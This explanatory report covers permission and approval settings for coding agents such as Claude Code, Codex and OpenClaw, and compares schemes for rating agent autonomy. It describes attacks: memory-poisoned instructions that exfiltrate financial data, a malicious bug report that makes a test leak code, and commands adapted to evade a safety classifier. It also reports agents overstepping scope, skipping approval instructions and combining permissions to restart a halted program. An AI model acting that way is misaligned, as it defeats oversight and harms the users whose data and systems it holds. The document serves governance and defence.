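Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read and edit files, run commands on the user's computer and connect to the internet. A permission mode determines which of these actions Claude Code takes without asking first. In its documentation from November 2026, Anthropic describes six modes.

| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
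|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files in the working folder; runs read-only commands | The user approves or rejects them |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands in that folder | The user approves or rejects them |
| Plan | Researches the task and writes a plan | Edits wait until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Reads and edits files in the working folder | A second AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks most of them |
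| Don't ask | The same as Manual, plus anything on a pre-approved list | Software denies them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few, such as deleting the home folder, still need approval by default |

A Claude Code user in Manual mode can switch to accept-edits mode by pressing Shift+Tab once. Under AWS's rule about modifying stored data, this moves the agent from Scope 2 to at least Scope 3. A request to run a command may also include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and raises the agent's autonomy for the rest of the session.

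In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules that allow or deny particular actions. It then allows read-only actions and most edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outsiders or permanently destroying files that existed before the session. When Claude Code runs this check itself, it withholds the contents of files and web pages from the classifier, so instructions hidden in them can't manipulate the classifier directly. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again, which is a simple way of lowering the agent's autonomy automatically.

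The developer can also change an agent's autonomy after a customer has adopted the agent. In February 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode on several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). By late November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organisations with special settings for US health data. A customer who had never opened the settings could therefore stop seeing most approval requests after an update, although Claude Code shows a notice the first time.

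Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for permission scope and autonomy. As of June 2026, the sandbox mode determines what Codex can do and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Never ask | Codex can read files but can't change anything |
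| Workspace-write | Ask on request | Codex works freely in the project folder, and asks before editing elsewhere or using the network |
| Workspace-write | Never ask | Codex works freely in the project folder and can't ask to go further |
| Full access | Never ask | Codex has no sandbox and needs no approvals |

Three of these combinations never involve the user, but the first is far less dangerous than the last, a difference that a single autonomy level would hide. OpenAI's recommended settings also depend, at least in effect, on whether changes can be undone. OpenAI suggests workspace-write for folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, and read-only for other folders.

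Settings with similar names can give agents different degrees of autonomy. Codex's "Auto" preset still requires the user's approval before the agent works outside the project folder, while Claude Code's auto mode leaves most such decisions to a classifier. An autonomy certificate for either product would have to specify these settings as well as the model, prompts and tools.

### What users do with the settings

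Anthropic's February study followed Claude Code sessions from start to finish and sampled 998,481 individual tool calls made by customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the tool calls by risk, autonomy and human involvement, because privacy constraints prevented the researchers from reading them.

Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Part of the increase may reflect people changing a default they disliked, since Claude Code started in Manual mode at the time.

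Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

The interpretation is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as sending an email.

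The rate per turn can also mislead, because experienced users may give the agent more to do in each turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions and a prompt from an expert to about 12. If the same figures applied to new and experienced users, new users would interrupt about 1% of actions and experienced users about 0.75%, so experienced users would be intervening less. This is only an illustration, because the later study measured expertise in the task rather than experience with Claude Code.

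The longest turns suggest that autonomy can rise without a new model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It grew smoothly across model releases, although it fell somewhat after mid-January. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds.

Among the sampled tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is hard to apply to theft because the researchers could only examine each call in isolation. The email assistant's search for the bank details would look reversible, even though it makes the irreversible disclosure possible. Nearly half of all calls came from software engineering, where people can often test and restore their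 work, so the share of irreversible calls may be higher in other fields.

The later study found that, in sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, such as which commands to run. Much of the danger lies in these decisions about how to carry out the work. Anthropic describes a case, adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (unused lines of work in a code project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server as well, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

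These figures come from one company's models. The later study also excludes sessions that run without a user present, so it leaves out many of the most autonomous agents.

### OpenClaw's permissive defaults

Claude Code and Codex come with a sandbox or an approval system that a company maintains. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through WhatsApp, Slack and other chat apps, leaves much more of the security to the person who installs it. Peter Steinberger created it as a hobby project, and it spread quickly after its release in November 2025. It can read and write files, send messages, remember past conversations and run add-ons called skills.

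IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, applies Singapore's framework to OpenClaw. By default, the agent inherits all the privileges of the account used to install it. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, it can open any file that the user can open, including those where it stores its own passwords and access tokens. In a shared Slack channel, it may accept instructions from anyone present.

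Other weaknesses make this access more dangerous. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, over 100 of them rated high and over 10 critical. By mid-February, security researchers had also found more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace.

An attacker can also use the agent's memory to spread an attack over several messages. In IMDA's example, one saved instruction tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares financial reports, and another tells it to export any such collection to an external backup. Each looks harmless on its own, but together they cause the agent to send the company's financial data to the attacker the next time someone asks for a report.

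IMDA advises against using the open-source version for systems that handle sensitive data or for other critical work. For other uses, it recommends changing much of the setup:

| Default or common setup | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| The agent runs on someone's main computer with that person's access | Use a separate device or cloud instance and an account with minimal privileges |
| One agent does everything | Use several agents with narrow roles |
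| Anyone in a connected channel can give instructions | Restrict who can reach the agent |
| The agent holds real passwords and tokens | Give it placeholders, and let a separate service insert the real ones for each request |
| The agent connects to the internet directly | Route its requests through a proxy that enforces a policy |
| Logs go to a temporary folder that empties at restart | Store them permanently |

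IMDA accepts that a personal assistant needs some autonomy and broad access to be useful. It wants people to take on the extra risk deliberately, not because they overlooked a default setting.

### Approvals that the model cannot skip

A deployer can instruct the model in OpenClaw to seek approval, for example by writing "ask me before deleting files", but the model may bypass or "forget" the instruction. IMDA therefore prefers approvals enforced by software for high-stakes and irreversible actions, as does Singapore's Cyber Security Agency in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*.

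If a Claude Code user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent shouldn't upload its changes, the classifier looks for that message in the conversation each time it checks an action. The message may be lost when Claude Code shortens a conversation that has become too long. For users who need a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which is stored in a settings file and applies in every mode, including bypass.

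The agent must also be unable to change an enforced approval requirement. OpenClaw has broad access to files by default, so it might be able to edit the settings that require approval. IMDA recommends putting kill switches, network limits and logging in a separate layer that the agent can't modify.

The deployer should then test the gate. IMDA suggests asking OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and checking that it stops, shows a preview and waits before it deletes anything. The tester should also refuse the agent's request for approval to see what it does next, and test the gate in the middle of a long task.

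### Defaults, ceilings and personal limits

The available guidance and product settings divide the work among three parties:

| Party | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Safe defaults and settings that software can enforce | Codex starts without network access |
| Deployer, usually through an administrator | The highest access and autonomy that users may choose | A company disables Claude Code's bypass mode |
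| User | Personal limits below that ceiling | An employee requires approval for purchases above a chosen amount |

OpenAI limits how much autonomy its own employees can give Codex. *Running Codex safely* describes a configuration that allows only the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes, so employees can't choose full access even though the product offers it. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

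Other people's files shouldn't be able to raise an agent's autonomy either. Developers often download projects written by strangers, and an attacker could include a settings file in one that turns off approvals. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file would start a session in auto or bypass mode.

IMDA adds that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have, and that organisations should record what users delegate. The limit on access prevents an employee from using an agent to open the salary folder without permission. A default installation of OpenClaw satisfies this limit, because the agent gets exactly the access of the person who installed it. However, that may be too much access in a shared channel, where a colleague who can't open the salary folder could ask the agent to read it. AWS tries to prevent this problem, known as the confused deputy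 problem, with its identity controls.

The rule also limits only permission scope. An accountant authorised to pay invoices could let an agent pay them all night without supervision, and the agent would never exceed the accountant's own access. A company that wants to prevent this needs a separate limit on autonomy.

A suitable limit on an agent's autonomy may differ between projects. CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant, lets users or organisations choose permissions for each project. Tencent suggests looser settings for an internal documentation site and stricter ones for a project with access to production systems. These choices can become outdated, for instance when someone adds a password for the customer database to a prototype with loose settings.

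IMDA suggests a full governance review when an agent's autonomy changes. A company can't hold one each time a developer presses Shift+Tab, but it can assess the most permissive combination that its administrator allows and assume that somebody will use it. It would then need a new assessment only when the administrator allows a more permissive combination, the developer changes a default or the agent gains access to something more sensitive.

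### Who is responsible when a user raises the autonomy

According to IMDA, the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it remain accountable for what it does. If an employee turns off the email assistant's approval gate and the assistant sends the bank details to a stranger, the company can't excuse the mistake to the supplier by blaming the employee's settings. It may discipline an employee who broke its policy, but it could also have prevented employees from turning the gate off.

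Claude Code asks users to accept responsibility when they first start a session with bypass mode enabled. The warning makes the danger clear, but it is poor evidence of informed consent. It does not appear in later sessions, and an organisation can record acceptance in its central settings, so an employee may never see the warning.

Someone who installs OpenClaw at home is both the deployer and the user, so no administrator can limit the agent's autonomy or share the responsibility. The developer's defaults matter most in this case because nobody else reviews the setup.

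IMDA advises organisations that buy agents from a supplier to clarify each side's obligations in the contract, though its framework is guidance and does not settle legal liability. For an agent such as Claude Code, the contract could require the supplier to give notice before changing a default that affects approvals. The buyer also needs someone to act on the notice. At the professional services firm PwC Singapore, one employee is accountable for the responsible use of a report-writing agent, while a technical team monitors model changes and manages updates so that users don't have to.

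### How often people catch a dangerous action

These arrangements usually rely on a person to approve the riskiest actions, so it matters how well people do this. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites the company's earlier figure of 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

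A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests are probably harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. The figure for plans shows that people engage with them more, but someone who rejects a plan may simply prefer another approach.

In an experiment, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which one of the permission requests contained a dangerous command. The developer website Hyrax reports that 143 of them (13.6%) blocked it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

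The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate. But fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since even fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have trusted the agent too much (automation bias) or may not have recognised the danger. Reducing the number of requests would therefore not make approval reliable on its own.

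The exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Paid testers had less to lose than developers working on their own systems, and Anthropic used the results to support its decision to make auto mode the default. An employee checking the recipient of an email also has an easier task than someone reading a complicated command.

The classifier is not a complete replacement either, because it missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. If an attacker could make three independent attempts, each with an 11% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. A skilled attacker could do better by adapting the command to the classifier. If the classifier blocks all three attempts, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user was the weaker check in the experiment, though three blocks in a row might make them more careful.

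Having both a person and the classifier check every command would help only slightly if their mistakes were independent. Together they would miss 0.864 × 0.11, or about 9.5%, of dangerous commands, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. People would help more if they caught the commands that the classifier tends to miss, for example because they know that a harmless-looking folder contains the only copy of a customer's data.

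Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules requiring human approval of every action, and that oversight should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene. The results support the first point for routine coding commands. But the deployer still needs a way to stop irreversible actions before they happen, such as a deny rule or a gate on a small number of requests.

### Measuring and improving approvals

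IMDA wants organisations to monitor override rates and response times, which are most useful together. A low override rate, like AWS's record of agreement, isn't enough to tell careful reviewers from careless ones, but response times can help. If the log shows that the employee who approves two hundred email replies a day got through them all in ten minutes, they spent an average of three seconds on each and can't have read them carefully. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

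A deployer can measure the catch rate directly by using the design of Anthropic's experiment. For example, it could occasionally insert a fake draft that sends bank details to an unfamiliar address, and have software discard the draft even if the employee approves it. Unlike the override rate or the response time, this would show whether the gate works for these employees and this task.

Several remedies reduce the number of approval requests. Codex doesn't ask for approval to work inside its sandbox. Users can also send eligible requests to a reviewer agent. OpenAI's policy lets this agent approve low- and medium-risk actions, requires sufficient authorisation from the user for high-risk ones and denies critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

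Other remedies make each request easier to judge. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification from the reviewer for high-risk actions. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, for instance that a command will back up a database without changing it. But a model that has read an attacker's instructions may leave a harmful side effect out of its explanation, so ordinary software should show the essential facts, such as the recipient of an email or the files a command will delete.

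An approval should also cover no more than the user intended. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, permission to edit files ends with the session, but permission to run commands can last indefinitely for a project or command. To reduce the risk that a lasting permission covers something the user didn't intend, CodeBuddy requires new approval when a later command looks suspicious. For example, if a user has approved a command that downloads documentation, the agent must ask again before running a similar one that also writes an unexpected file.

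None of these measures helps a reviewer who can't evaluate the action at all. IMDA gives the example of people using agents to write software without the engineering knowledge to review it. Such use may be common, because Anthropic found that coding sessions had verified success almost as often for people outside software occupations (29%) as for people in software occupations (34%). For users who can't review the code, a narrow sandbox or a review by a qualified colleague offers more protection than another approval request.

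## One agent classified under every scheme

A company that wants an autonomy level to decide an agent's controls needs the level to be precise. Four tests show whether it is:

- Different assessors give the same agent the same level.
- Every configuration of an agent fits exactly one level.
- The level determines which controls the agent must have.
- Someone can verify the level on the running system, without relying on documents or the developer's word.

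This is more than SAE asks of its driving levels, which serve mainly as a shared vocabulary.

### A bug-fixing agent, with and without approval

Suppose an agent fixes bugs in a company's online shop. A developer picks a report from a public bug tracker and assigns it to the agent. The agent reads the report, edits the company's private code and runs the tests without asking anyone. When the tests pass, the company's release system blocks the agent from releasing the new version to production, the live system that customers use, until the developer approves it. The agent also contacts the developer if it lacks a password.

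The company then removes the approval gate and changes nothing else, so the agent releases each fix as soon as the tests pass. The table shows where each scheme places the agent on a quick reading, and marks the placements that become doubtful on a closer one.

| Scheme | With approval | Without approval | Does the result move? | What is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User roles | Level 4, approver | Level 5, observer | Yes | Level 5 |
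| ExxonMobil's permission levels | A3, supervised action | A4, goal-directed autonomy | Yes | A4 |
| Cloud Security Alliance's six levels | Level 3, conditional | Level 4, high | Yes | Level 4 |
| Cloud Security Alliance's risk score | 36 | 54 | Yes | 36 |
| Amazon's scopes | Scope 3 | Scope 3 | No | Nothing, while a human starts each task |
| TrustX risk tiers | High | High | No | Little |
| Meta's Rule of Two | All three properties, with supervision | All three properties, without the required supervision | Yes | Whether the supervision was ever enough |
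| Singapore's and the Five Eyes agencies' guidance | No level; the gate follows their advice | No level; the company departs from their advice | Yes | Whether a release is high-stakes |
| NIST's planned overlays | Single agent | Single agent | No | Nothing |

### Checking the placements

On a strict reading of the user-role scale, the bug-fixing agent stays at Level 4 because it still asks for missing passwords, even though the developer no longer approves anything and nobody checks its releases. Feng and colleagues give the Level 5 user only an off switch, and their Level 5 agent keeps trying or finds a way around obstacles. The company could move its agent to Level 5 by removing the password requests, but that would matter much less to customers than removing the release checks did.

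An assisted evaluation wouldn't settle whether the agent is Level 4 or Level 5, because the result depends on where each benchmark task ends. If the task ends when the tests pass, a competent agent succeeds alone and is Level 5, even with the release gate in place. If the task ends with a release, the same agent needs an approval and is Level 4.

The agent's level under ExxonMobil's scheme depends on whether a release is reversible. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the levels, treats a coding agent's commits to a source-control repository as reversible. The bug-fixing agent's edits therefore fit A3 without approval. A release is harder to place. The company can restore the previous version in minutes, which suggests A3 even without the gate. But if the faulty version has charged customers twice or deleted their orders, restoring the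 old code won't refund the charges or recover the orders, which suggests A4.

The agent's capability rating could instead decide whether a human checks each release. Zheng and colleagues list "some AI coding tools" at C3 and "advanced AI coding agents" at C4, and people could disagree about which rating fits this agent. A C3 rating would cap it at A3, so if a release counts as A4, the company would have to keep the gate.

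Under the Cloud Security Alliance's six levels, the agent starts at Level 3 because it acts freely within a boundary (development but not production) and refers anything beyond it to a human. Without the gate, it seems to reach Level 4. But if the company replaced the gate with software that allowed releases only to one part of the shop and only during office hours, the agent would still be acting within enforced boundaries, as at Level 3. It is unclear how narrow the boundaries must be to keep the agent at Level 3, but this determines whether a review board or the company's executives must authorise it.

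For the Alliance's risk score, an assessor might give the agent 3 for criticality because revenue depends on the shop, 3 for permission because the agent can change production, and a middle value of 2 for impact. If the gate keeps autonomy at 2, the score is 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36. Removing the gate raises autonomy to 3 and the score to 54. But the definition of a 3 for autonomy includes launching jobs, and a test run is a job. An assessor who noticed this would score the agent at 54 with or without the gate.

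Amazon's scheme puts the agent firmly in Scope 3 because it already edits code without approval for each change. It stays there when it starts releasing code to customers, with the same list of controls, because a developer still assigns every bug. If the company kept the release gate but let new bug reports start the agent automatically, the agent would look more like Scope 4, since the scope depends on who starts the work rather than who approves the release.

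Under the Rule of Two, the agent's original configuration may not have enough supervision. The agent reads public text, has access to private code and changes stored data, so it has all three of the rule's properties before it asks for a release. A malicious bug report could lead it to write a test that sends the private code to an attacker, and the test would run before anyone approved anything. The release gate provides enough supervision only if the tests run in a sandbox with no network access.

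Levels written for coding agents fit this case better. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording evidence about such agents' work, places an agent at Level 2 if it edits code and hands it back without approval for each step, and at Level 4 if it merges and deploys code within a policy. The bug-fixing agent moves directly from Level 2 to Level 4 because Level 3 is for agents that build on one another's work. Level 4's requirements include a signed record of where each piece of software came from, a log that people can replay, and automatic loss of the level if results get worse.

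Other scales measure abilities that the gate doesn't affect. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a six-level scale by Mirsky, on which a Level 3 agent must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a human. The study's agents sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but reached only Level 2 because they could not reliably recognise their limits. The bug-fixing agent would have the same level with or without the gate. A higher level could even make it safer, because it would recognise when to stop.

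### TrustX and its scoring

The TrustX framework of Liu and colleagues puts the bug-fixing agent in the highest of its three tiers in both configurations. The agent scores 3 for system reach because it reads from a third party's bug tracker, and 3 for blast radius (the scale of potential harm) because its mistakes can affect the public. A single 3 puts an agent in the top tier, so removing the gate can't raise the tier further.

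The assessor also averages the twelve scores, and an average of 1.5 or more makes an agent at least medium-risk. The average can't affect the tier, although Liu and colleagues write that it helps separate low from medium risk. An agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, in which case the average is also 1. If any score is higher, the highest score already determines the tier.

An extra classification for coding assistants has four deployment models. The bug-fixing agent fits two of them: an autonomous agent that may skip approvals and an agent connected to production. The overlap matters little because the deployment model only helps the assessor choose a user-role level and isn't part of the calculation.

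Liu and colleagues haven't validated the framework on real systems or compared the scores of independent assessors. They illustrate it with typical agents of seven kinds, and some of the results conflict with their definitions. They expect a tool that only autocompletes code to be low-risk, but their example scores as medium-risk because it keeps some memory during a session and can see confidential code. Their payment agent gets a 1 for action authority, which means "read-only or advisory", although they describe such agents as executing purchases and payments. A score of 3 would have moved it from medium to high risk.

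Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that users may reach different results. They also describe each assessment as a snapshot and advise repeating it after significant changes.

### Inspecting an agent's code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to rate agents without running them, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of harm during a test. They inspected applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and rated each as lower, middle or higher autonomy on five attributes: the actions the application can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, when it consults a human, and what people can observe.

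Some ratings come almost directly from settings. AutoGen has a setting for human input, with the values "always", "terminate" and "never", and an agent set to "never" gets the highest autonomy rating for that attribute. Even this setting can mislead, because an agent set to "always" asks for input after every step but may continue after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply.

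Three researchers rated ten applications. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.65 on human involvement but 0.30 on actions. The low agreement on actions complicates the case for basing controls on what an agent can do, because developers can add their own tools or a second framework, which reviewers may miss or judge differently.

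The figure for actions may overstate the disagreement. The final ratings put eight of the ten applications in the same category, and *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) points out that measures like kappa come out low when one rating dominates.

Inspecting the bug-fixing agent's code would not reveal that the company had removed its approval gate, because the gate is part of the company's release system and removing it doesn't change the agent's code. An inspector would also have to look at the release system, the agent's credentials and the network.

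Cihon and colleagues also raise the harder question of whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions require approval, so even someone who understood the code perfectly would have to judge the consequences of those actions to assign a level.

### How often assessors agree

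Most of the other evidence comes from similar judgements rather than from the schemes themselves. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two coders used a five-level scale to rate how much work people had delegated to AI. They chose the same level only half the time but never differed by more than one level.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a similar pattern between two assessors who rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% of the controls and were within one level of each other on 96.7%. They often disagreed when documents described a control but the evidence didn't show that software enforced it. Assessors of agents face the same difficulty when they have to distinguish an instruction to ask for approval from a mechanism that blocks the action until someone approves it.

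Experts also disagree about tasks. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement was feasible in different work tasks, and their agreement was 0.51 on a scale similar to kappa.

Agreement was much higher when Choudhuri and colleagues classified survey answers about how much AI autonomy developers would accept. Two researchers independently classified 67 of the 448 sets of answers and reached a kappa of 0.94. They only had to interpret what a person had written, whereas an assessor of a running agent must first find out what it can do and which controls work. This suggests that clear definitions are not enough to produce agreement if assessors have different evidence.

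Naik and colleagues directly tested the effect of evidence, although they rated how well developers had engineered an agent, not its autonomy. Language models judged 30 public agents on an eight-level scale. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but when they saw different evidence, only 11 of 22 did. The higher figure is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because 17 of the 18 agents that received a definite level had the same one.

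The closest evidence for the user-role levels comes from the AI Agent Index, where Staufer and colleagues found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 entries. But the entries also cover details such as prices and release dates, and a second person reviewed an existing answer rather than rating the agent from scratch. So the figure doesn't measure how often two assessors would independently choose the same level.

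Companies could help assessors agree by giving them all the same list of evidence, including the live settings and the results of trying to bypass each gate. A one-level error would still matter where neighbouring levels have very different consequences, as with the Alliance's Levels 3 and 4.

### The least precise part of each scheme

| Scheme | Least precise part | Does the result determine the controls? | Can someone verify it on the running system? |
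|---|---|---|---|
| User roles | Which actions are consequential | No, mainly how the user takes part | Partly, where software enforces the stops |
| ExxonMobil's levels | Whether an action is reversible | No, reviewers choose the safeguards | Partly, by testing the safeguards |
| Amazon's scopes | How much an agent in a given scope can reach | Partly, through short lists | Mostly, by attempting a change without approval |
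| Alliance's six levels | Where a bounded scope becomes a broad one | Partly, through the mechanisms each level needs | Mostly, by testing those mechanisms |
| Alliance's risk score | Which tier a total belongs to | Partly, how many controls more than which | Only some of the facts behind the scores |
| TrustX tiers | How to apply the wording of the dimensions | Partly, through examples for each tier | Only some of the facts behind the scores |
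| Rule of Two | What counts as a sensitive system | Yes for whether supervision is necessary, no for how much | Mostly, by checking tools and connections |
| Singapore's factors | How to weigh them against one another | No | There is no level to verify |
| Five Eyes guidance | What counts as low-risk or high-impact | No | There is no level to verify |

Most of these gaps concern consequences rather than autonomy. Assessors can usually tell whether a human approves a release but may disagree about whether the release is consequential, reversible or high-impact. A more detailed scale of human involvement wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

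### The Defense Science Board's objection

The US military had a similar debate about unmanned vehicles. The Defense Science Board, which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed many studies of levels of autonomy that the Department of Defense had funded. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Board's report, concluded that the studies had wasted time and money and were counterproductive for design, and it advised the department to stop using such levels.

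Its main argument is that a system can be at more than one level at the same time, because it performs several functions at once and some may need a human while others don't. The division of work also changes between the phases of a mission, such as take-off, flight and landing. The bug-fixing agent has the same problem, since it edits code on its own but originally needed a human for the release.

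The Board also argued that levels focus designers on the machine instead of on how people and machines work together. Sheridan's early scale described how a human and a computer were interacting at a given moment, but later planners treated each level as the next thing to build. According to the Board, the resulting designs were brittle, and the military had to add staff to cover their gaps.

The Board recommended that designers decide explicitly which functions to give the human and which to give the computer, and let the division vary with the mission phase and the user's place in the command structure. It also recommended that they make trade-offs visible, such as the one between doing expected tasks efficiently and adapting to surprises.

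A defender of levels can reply that the Board criticised them as a guide to designing vehicles, while a company may need them only to decide who must approve what. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers, risk specialists and engineers often assess agents together, and that people may ignore a complicated framework or apply it inconsistently. A few rough levels give these groups a common vocabulary and a way to send riskier agents to more senior reviewers, as MSD does.

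The reply is convincing as long as the reviewer then looks at what the agent can do. If an assessor rates the bug-fixing agent one level too high, the company loses some time to an unnecessary review, and if the rating is one level too low, a careful reviewer can still notice the missing release gate. But a company that took its list of controls straight from the level would have no later review to catch the error, and the Board's argument that one system can be at several levels would fully apply.

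### Work that avoids a single scale

Some recent authors report several ratings instead of one. Cihon and colleagues keep their five attributes separate. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) organises ways of evaluating agents around five dimensions: autonomy, interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores seven dimensions of self-directed behaviour from 0 to 5. Each dimension gets one score for when the system has a task from a user and another for when it is idle, and the two averages are never combined. Claude Code averaged 2.29 when active and 0.57 when idle, and everything it did while idle came from schedules that users had set. A single average of about 1.4 would have hidden the difference between the two states.

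The scores are weak evidence because Presgraves was the only rater and developed the system that scored highest. The scale also measures whether a system acts on its own initiative, so the bug-fixing agent's score might not change when the company removes its release gate. Separate ratings preserve more information, but a company still has to choose ratings that reflect its security risks.

### Rating each action separately

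The Defense Science Board's advice to divide work by function suggests rating an agent's actions instead of the agent. For the bug-fixing agent, a security team could use a table like this:

| Action | Human involvement | What a malicious bug report could cause | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a bug report | None | The attacker's text reaches the model | Yes, by starting a fresh session without saved notes |
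| Edit code | None | The agent adds a security flaw | Yes, by restoring the earlier version |
| Run tests | None | A test sends private code to the attacker | No |
| Release to production | Approval at first, then none | The flaw reaches customers | Only partly |

Removing the gate changes only the last row, so the team can see what changed. The table also shows a danger that most of the levels don't cover, because the tests need a sandbox without network access whether or not a human approves releases. An engineer can check each row by attempting the action and seeing whether anything stops it.

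People may also agree more when they classify smaller units of work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, agreement was 50% for the overall level of delegation but 91% when people coded planning, implementation, review and outcome separately. The categories also differed, so the smaller units may not explain the whole improvement.

Rating each action separately still requires judging consequences, such as how bad a faulty release would be. Rating actions or workflows separately can also miss harm from a combination of permitted actions.

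Sahoo and Shenk (2026) demonstrate this in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* with a simple model of five agents that run a computing system. The government has lawfully ordered that one program be stopped. From the model's normal starting state, no single agent can restart the program, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can. The smallest of these groups has two agents, each following its own rules. One marks the program as critical and creates a standby copy that the order doesn't cover, and the other starts the copy.

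The result depends on the combined permissions, so it would be the same if one agent held all of them. Sahoo and Shenk worked out this result by hand and ran no experiment, so it shows that such combinations are possible but not that they are common.

A security team can look for these combinations with the taint tracing that Singapore's IMDA recommends. The bug-fixing agent has at least two dangerous paths. One runs from the bug report through a test to the network, and another from the bug report through an edit to a release. A sandbox without network access blocks the first. The release gate was the only human check on the second, so a company that removes it needs another way to catch malicious code, such as an independent review of every change prompted by a stranger's report.
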